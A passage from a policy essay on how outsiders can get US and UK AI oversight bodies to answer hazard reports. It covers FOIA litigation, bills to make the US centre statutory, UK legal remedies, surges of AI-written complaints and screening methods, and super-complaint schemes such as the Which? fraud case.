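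The group argued that the records would be useless if released on the normal schedule, because each new model goes through the framework and the next one may arrive within weeks. Courts sometimes accept arguments about urgency. *Injunction Request Partially Granted In FOIA Row* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that, in another case, a judge in Washington ordered the Justice Department to speed up its handling of requests about voter data.

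Here the two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of withheld documents that the government had to provide:

| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberations |
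| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

The list doesn't include any terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid.

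The government's argument is strongest on the names of the trusted partners. Hackers would like to know which companies have early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists.

Its argument for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified records, and the official quoted in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but the judge could ask who did so and when. The exemption for deliberations generally doesn't protect a policy an agency has adopted and now applies, as the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975). The government may reply that a voluntary framework isn't law, or that the document is a confidential presidential communication. Judges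 also tend to defer to officials on national security.

The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urges the president to publish the framework but accepts that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of it.

The lawsuit has at least produced a refusal with reasons 12 weeks after the request, while the chlorpyrifos petitioners waited almost ten years for theirs. But even a complete win would only give the public seven pages of text and some names. It wouldn't require the government to test a model properly, or to listen to someone who thinks the tests missed something.

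### Bills that would give the centre a statute

Two 2026 bills would write the centre into law. Their provisions on the centre compare as follows:

| | U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) | U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for setting up the centre | 60 days | 90 days |
| New enforcement powers | None | None |
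| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | The director may publish combined data that doesn't identify companies |
| Company information | Exempt from FOIA | Exempt from FOIA if the company considers it confidential |
| Duty to accept or answer hazard reports | None | None |

The House bill would require the centre to support the exchange of information about risks between outside organisations and the government. This might encourage staff to set up a channel for receiving such information, but the requirement is too vague for a court to enforce. The Senate bill comes a little closer to giving outsiders a voice, because it would require the director to consult, at least every three months, a consortium that includes civil society groups. A court could probably order the director to hold a missed consultation, but not to act on what the members said.

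Both bills would also make FOIA less useful for holding the centre accountable. At present, the government has to show that company information fits an existing exemption before withholding it. The House bill would exempt everything a developer gives the centre for its work. It would also stop federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. If a company admitted to CAISSI that its model was dangerous, California's attorney general might have to prove the danger from other evidence.

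A statute would still make the centre harder to sideline or abolish, and it would give the centre a few clear duties. For example, the House bill gives the centre 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers. A House committee considered that bill in late June, according to Transformer.

Transformer also describes a more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and put it in charge of licensing the auditors that leading developers would have to hire. Developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' advice. But if the centre kept licensing a careless auditor, there would at least be a decision to challenge. As of July, the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

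### What outsiders can do about the UK institute

The UK also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the minister renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). He explained in a statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025) that the institute focuses on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, and doesn't decide what counts as bias. A report about unfair hiring software would therefore go to another body.

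SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a government promise to put the UK institute on a statutory footing, but the institute still has none. When an MP asked about statutory powers, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

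A claim for judicial review would be against the minister, because the institute is part of a government department. UK courts can review ministers' actions that have no basis in statute, and they are more willing than US federal courts to hear campaign groups. It would be difficult to show that the institute acted unlawfully. If staff ignored the biologist's email, she would probably have to argue that no reasonable official could have done so, and judges rarely accept that argument when officials are choosing between urgent tasks.

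She would have a better case if AISI had publicly promised to answer every hazard report within a month. UK courts can require public bodies to keep clear promises and follow published policies unless there is a good reason not to.

Human rights law could matter more after a disaster. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), experts warned the authorities that methane at a rubbish tip in Istanbul could explode. The authorities did too little, and two years after the warning an explosion killed 39 people who lived nearby. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, which people can also rely on in UK courts. A government that ignored a specific and credible warning about an AI model might face a similar claim. But the Turkish authorities were responsible for the tip, whereas AISI doesn't control the models it tests.

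The department normally has 20 working days to answer an information request. If it refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commission, which can order the department to release the information. National security and commercial confidentiality would probably protect most test results, but they might not protect an internal record, such as an email, showing that nobody had time to look at a report.

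The Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate government departments, so AISI's status doesn't prevent an investigation. But the biologist would still need an MP's help, and her fear that a stranger might make a virus probably wouldn't count as a personal injustice.

### The Joint Committee's proposals

UK regulators have legal powers that AISI lacks, but they mostly can't use them until a company or public body starts using an AI system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the law often puts responsibility on the organisation using a system instead of the company that designed it. Regulators can't test systems before release or keep dangerous ones off the market, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

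People may also struggle to work out where to complain. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators deal with AI in some way, but none specialises in it. An Ofcom official told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers apply to how people use AI in the industries it regulates. If a model is dangerous in itself but nobody has yet used it for a particular purpose, a complaint about it may not fit any regulator's remit.

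The committee wants an AI Bill and an independent regulator, which would be the central contact point for concerns and could punish companies that break the rules. High-risk systems would need advance approval. The committee would also ban very powerful AI that risks widespread and serious harm, including AI that could escape human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

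A single contact point would help someone who doesn't know where to write. But the committee's announcement doesn't include a time limit for answering, and people who complain to the data protection regulator can wait a long time even though they know where to complain.

The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complains that it hadn't appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments. The two-month limit for replying is a convention, so the committee can't enforce it in court.

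### Would legal duties help?

The case against imposing duties on the institutes is that developers might tell them less. AISI depends on companies for access to unreleased models. This access seems to produce results, since Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI in their safety documents with finding several vulnerabilities. A company that expects its disclosures to appear in a lawsuit will have its lawyers review them closely, and it may stop offering early access. The sponsors of the US bills seem to share this worry, since the bills include confidentiality clauses.

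Voluntary cooperation has already proved unreliable. In the EU, the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered weren't enough. The UK Parliament or the US Congress could make its country's institute less dependent on companies' goodwill by giving it a legal right to see models. A company could still comply grudgingly, by handing over the model without explaining where to look for problems.

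One way to protect candour is to keep testing separate from enforcement. US pilots can report safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, while the aviation regulator enforces the rules. The Joint Committee's plan for a new regulator would allow a similar split. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead turn AISI into a regulator with enforcement powers. That would give the power to act to the people who understand the models, but it would also give companies more reason to be guarded with AISI.

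A duty to answer hazard reports threatens cooperation much less than a duty to publish test results or punish companies. AISI or CAISSI could tell the biologist within a month whether an expert had read her evidence and whether the institute had passed it to a body with power to act, without revealing anything the developer had said in confidence. The main burden would be staff time, a serious concern for a centre with $15 million a year, so any statute that creates the duty should also fund the staff to carry it out.

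## Complaint floods and the filters used against them

The more reports arrive, the more staff time a duty to answer would take. Several complaint bodies have already seen complaints jump, and they partly blame chatbots. But people can flood an agency without modern AI, as they did in one of the largest floods on record, five years before ChatGPT.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, published the results of an investigation into them in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports her finding that nearly 18 million were fake. They came from three sources:

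- Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments against the rules, at about 50 cents each.
- A 19-year-old student in California used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under fake names.
- Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments in favour.

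The industry group's campaign relied on "lead generators", companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but invented the responses instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* explains that one advertising company copied the details of about 1.4 million people from a data breach. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

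The campaign's organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing the rules. The FCC did repeal them, but that doesn't show that the fake comments worked. Fake comments supporting the rules outnumbered fake comments opposing them by about 800,000, so if the FCC had simply counted comments, the fakes would have given it slightly more reason to keep the rules. The clearer harm was to the people who wrote the four million or so genuine comments, since about four-fifths of all comments were fake. Millions of other people had their names attached to opinions they had never expressed.

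A flood of complaints is harder to manage than a flood of comments on a proposed rule if the regulator owes each complainant an answer. An agency making a rule can answer a million copies of the same argument with one paragraph.

### More complaints in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent growth in submissions looks different from the net neutrality case. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or credible outsiders linked a surge in submissions to AI. In most of them, ordinary people acting in good faith had a chatbot write the text and submitted it themselves. A few were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the US. The paper included only surges already attributed to AI, so its data can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

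These are the totals for four bodies that have linked their own growth to AI:

| Body | 2024 | 2025 | What the total includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | Complaints, most of them outside its mandate |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 | Complaints, most of them inadmissible |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | 11,091 | 16,160 | Complaints and requests for advice |
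| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 3,187,900 | 6,635,400 | Complaints, with up to four from a single form |

Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54%. The office thinks this is partly because chatbots are telling people that it exists. The chatbots often give bad advice, and complaints outside the office's mandate rose from 1,389 to 2,249. AI doesn't explain all of these, which include mass complaints about the Middle East and Romania's annulled presidential election. Complaints within the mandate also rose, from 875 to 1,241, making up about 30% of the total increase, and the office opened 19% more inquiries. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* puts its staff at around 75.

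The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions use personal data. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, it received nearly five times as many complaints in 2025 as in 2024 and links the increase to AI tools. Many of the complaints were about companies or national authorities, which other regulators oversee.

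Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many EU cases against large technology companies. Its chairperson wrote of a 45% increase in complaints, a figure that includes people asking for advice. Of the 16,160 cases, 3,385 went on to the commission's complaint-handling process, a rise of 27%. The commission says many people used AI to write their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork and often produced inaccurate or invalid requests. Its responses have slowed. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that the commission was on course to receive more than 20,000 cases in 2026, and that some people had pasted their chatbot prompts into the complaint form.

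The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints to financial companies and tracks their replies. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that complaints doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. About 88% concerned credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. The bureau blames credit repair companies, financial advice on social media, and "bad actors" using AI to send spurious complaints.

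AI can't fully explain the rise in complaints to the CFPB, because they nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It's also unclear how many of the complaints are spurious. Companies returned about 8% of the complaints they received because they suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns, so the figure depends heavily on how one company defines fraud. Companies also reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received. Some of these corrections may have removed accurate entries that a credit bureau couldn't verify in time, which is what a dishonest credit repair company would hope for. Even so, a 40% relief rate seems unlikely if most of these complaints were fraudulent.

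Freedom of information requests to UK public bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to more than 24,000 in 2025, according to government figures cited by Local Government Lawyer. Complaints to the data protection regulator have also risen sharply. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum reports figures he obtained showing a recent sharp rise at the UK's main complaints services. He suggests chatbots as a possible cause but notes that direct evidence is limited. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* describes many public servants blaming chatbots for complaints that have grown in number and length.

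A limit on the number of complaints does not limit their length. Schmitz and colleagues write that German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, have received AI-written submissions of more than 4,000 pages. One such submission could take longer to read than a hundred short ones.

### Why a flood makes screening harder

An invented example shows how a rise in reports affects a body that screens them. Suppose an AI oversight body receives 10,000 hazard reports a year, 100 of which describe a serious danger. It uses a quick screen to decide which reports an expert should read. The screen catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly sends on 5% of the others.

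| | 10,000 reports | 50,000 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious reports | 100 | 100 |
| Serious reports that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Other reports that pass | 495 | 2,495 |
| Total for experts to read | 585 | 2,585 |
| Share of those that are serious | 15% | 3.5% |

The screen is just as accurate in the second column, but the experts' work has more than quadrupled. If they have time for 600 reports a year, they can read everything that passes in the first case but less than a quarter in the second. If they choose at random in the second case, they will find about 21 of the 90 serious reports. They may also become careless after reading dozens of harmless reports in a row.

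To bring the pile back to 585, the screen would have to let through only 1% of the harmless reports without missing more of the serious ones, but stricter screens usually miss more serious reports.

The example assumes that a flood brings no new serious reports, which is probably too pessimistic. The European Ombudsman's extra complaints included hundreds within its mandate. If the 50,000 reports contained 200 serious ones, 180 would pass the filter and make up 7% of the experts' pile. The experts would still have too much to read, but a body that turned people away to get back to 10,000 reports would probably lose many of the new warnings.

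### Better forms and identity checks

The simplest filter is a complaint form with the right questions. Until October 2025, the European Ombudsman registered and processed every complaint that arrived by email. It now replies to emailed complaints with a standard message that explains its mandate and links to an online form. It redirected 459 emails this way in 2025. The share of complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two. Some senders may have given up because they found the form difficult, but anyone willing to fill it in could still complain.

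Identity checks work better against fake names. Even a simple check would have made it much harder for one student to submit millions of comments. Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity systems, partly because these systems let an agency limit how many requests each person makes. In the EU, a data protection authority would have to use such a limit carefully, since the number of complaints alone doesn't make them excessive. Identity checks also do little about the good-faith users behind most of the recent cases, because those users give their own names.

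The CFPB's changes show how a filter can favour the companies that people complain about. Since February 2026, people have had to read several notices before complaining. Someone with an error on a credit report must first dispute it with the credit bureau and wait up to 45 days. According to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*, the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the bureau indicates that the person didn't do this. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) reports that in June the CFPB also announced two-factor login and plans to check addresses.

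The credit bureaus' trade group had asked for a prominent notice, two-factor login and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accuses the CFPB of "acting in cahoots" with the industry. The CFPB's notices appear even to people complaining about a mortgage or a debt collector.

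An industry request doesn't prove regulatory capture, and two-factor login is a reasonable protection for any system that handles financial records. Closing a complaint on a credit bureau's word alone is much harder to defend. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, the person said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, though the CFPB has noted that companies report different figures. If an AI oversight body dropped a hazard report whenever the developer denied having heard from the sender, the developer could block almost any report.

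Identity checks also shut out people without a phone or a fixed address. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that industry groups have suggested limiting how many complaints can come from one internet address. Such a limit could block people who share a connection in a library or shelter. For AI hazards, the most serious loss would be reports from employees who fear retaliation. The EU AI Office accepts anonymous reports from these employees, and other oversight bodies could do the same while asking anonymous senders for more evidence.

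### Fees for professional filers

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial companies. Consumers pay nothing to use it. Law firms and claims companies were bringing cases for them in bulk, some with little evidence. Since April 2025 the service has charged these firms £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, or £75 if the consumer wins. Charities and relatives who help someone for free don't pay.

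The discount is supposed to reward representatives who choose good cases. A firm that wins half its cases pays an average of £162.50 per case, while one that wins a tenth pays £232.50. But if a consumer has a strong claim worth £300 and the representative takes 30% of it, the representative would earn £90 and pay £75, even after winning. Most firms would turn the case down. The fee therefore shuts out people with small claims who can't manage a complaint alone, even when their claims are valid.

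It also doesn't apply to someone who files their own complaint with a chatbot's help. Extending it to everyone would cover these people, but would deter poorer people most. Australia's government has considered reintroducing fees for freedom of information requests after a surge in AI-written requests.

Fees would work poorly for hazard reports. Nobody wins compensation by reporting a dangerous model, so a university group could not recover a £250 fee that way. A company trying to obstruct a rival would hardly notice the cost.

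### Grouping duplicates and sorting with AI

A body that receives a thousand copies of the same letter can treat them as one. This worked reasonably well when campaigns used templates, but a chatbot can word each copy differently. Chatbots may also make limits such as the one-species rule for US wildlife petitions less effective at discouraging mass filing.

Grouping similar complaints can also hide useful evidence. If 50 hospitals separately report that the same AI system is missing tumours, the number of reports is a reason to act quickly. The most useful fact might appear in only one of them, such as that the failures began after a software update. Someone who reads only the first report and files the rest as duplicates would miss it. An oversight body can avoid much of this by recording how many independent people sent each kind of report and by checking each report for details the others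 lack. The UK data protection regulator already counts complaints about each organisation.

AI could do some of this searching. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in response to a surge. Most of the tools handled a single step, such as detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil or analysing comments on local planning in the UK. The Financial Ombudsman Service says in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that it uses AI to help staff identify the central issue in a case faster, but will never use it to replace their judgement.

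AI sorting is most likely to overlook reports from people who write badly, write in a less common language, or describe a danger unlike anything in earlier reports, and unfamiliar dangers are a particular concern for an AI oversight body. Filers can also learn which features raise a report's score and have a chatbot add them, so a carefully written false report might score higher than a frightened employee's genuine one. If the oversight body rents its sorting model from a major developer, it also depends on a company that some of the reports will be about.

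Experts can check for these failures by reading a random sample of rejected reports. In the invented example, the screen rejects 10 serious reports among more than 9,400, so a sample of 500 would probably contain none or one, too few to measure the miss rate well. The body could get a better estimate by mixing in test reports whose seriousness it already knows, including badly written ones.

### Super-complaints and the Which? case

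A super-complaint lets one trusted group combine many people's problems into a single, well-researched complaint. The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 set up the main scheme. A government minister designates the groups that may use it. They include the consumer association Which?, Citizens Advice, and the Campaign for Real Ale, which represents beer drinkers. A designated group can complain that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The competition regulator then has 90 days to publish a response saying what it will do, if anything, and why.

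The regulator can still refuse to act. In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale complained about pubs that have to buy their beer from their landlords, and the regulator replied on time that it would take no action.

Parliament later created a similar scheme for the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the networks that banks use to move money. Which? used it on 23 September 2016 to complain about fraud in which criminals trick people into transferring money to them. Banks generally refunded customers when a thief used their card, but not when customers had authorised a transfer themselves. Which? wanted the regulator to consider making banks bear more of the loss, to give them a reason to stop the fraud.

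The case then developed as follows:

1. **December 2016.** The regulator replied after 84 days. It agreed that banks could do more, but said there wasn't enough evidence to justify making them liable. It also found that the data on these frauds were poor and told the industry to collect better figures.
2. **November 2017.** The new figures showed that customers had lost about £100 million in the first half of the year, and that banks had returned only about a quarter of it. The regulator proposed a system of refunds.
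3. **May 2019.** Several large banks adopted a voluntary code and promised to refund customers who had taken reasonable care. Banks applied it unevenly, and many victims still got nothing.
4. **June 2023.** The regulator had come to favour compulsory refunds but needed a change in the law. Parliament passed one, and required it to bring in the refunds.
5. **October 2024.** Refunds became compulsory for most transfers of this kind between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it split the cost.

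The 90-day limit forced the regulator to take a position early, though Which? still waited just over eight years for the remedy. The regulator had refused for lack of evidence, so it then had to find out how large the problem was, and the figures made the refusal hard to maintain. It's hard to say how much credit Which? deserves for the final result, since losses kept growing and newspapers and members of Parliament were also demanding action.

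Super-complaints rarely flood regulators, because few groups can make them and those groups want to protect their reputations. Groups have used the Enterprise Act scheme less than once a year on average. Anyone else with good evidence has to persuade a designated group to take up the case, and a group that deals mainly with household bills may not understand a report about an AI model's hacking ability. Designation also gives ministers a say over who can demand an answer, so they could keep out a group that has embarrassed them.

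For these reasons, super-complaints seem better as an addition to an open reporting channel than as a replacement for one. They suit problems that recur across many cases, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, but they are too slow for urgent warnings. An engineer who learns that a company will release a dangerous model next week can't wait for a charity to write a report and a regulator to spend 90 days answering it.

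### Can a super-complaint reach an AI chatbot?

The Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search services in the UK, has its own super-complaint scheme, in force since the end of December 2025. Groups can complain to Ofcom that a feature of regulated services or the conduct of their providers is causing significant harm or creates a material risk of it. They can also complain about serious effects on freedom of expression.

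Under the Online Safety Act scheme, Ofcom decides whether a group qualifies when the group complains, rather than ministers designating groups in advance. The group has to represent users or other members of the public, be independent of the companies that the Act regulates, and have expertise in online safety. A complaint about a single company also has to be particularly important or concern a particularly large number of people. Ofcom normally has 90 days to respond after accepting that a group qualifies. The scheme is more open than the Enterprise Act one, though individuals still can't use it.

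Whether the scheme covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. In November 2024 Ofcom said that the Act applies to services where people can share chatbots or AI-generated material with other users, and to AI tools that search across several websites. Services that generate pornography also have duties under the Act. But a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the web may fall outside the Act.

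This gap mattered in early 2026, when people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Ofcom could investigate X, where users shared the images, but said the Act didn't let it investigate the creation of such images on the separate Grok service. In February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Super-complaints would cover those chatbots only if the change also made them "regulated services".

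Many leading chatbots now search the web, so a charity could probably bring a super-complaint about one that encourages self-harm. A complaint about a model's ability to attack hospital networks would be much harder to bring. The company may sell that model directly to businesses, outside any service that Ofcom regulates. Even if the model also powers a regulated chatbot, Ofcom's powers mostly concern what users can see and share on that chatbot, not what the model could do elsewhere.
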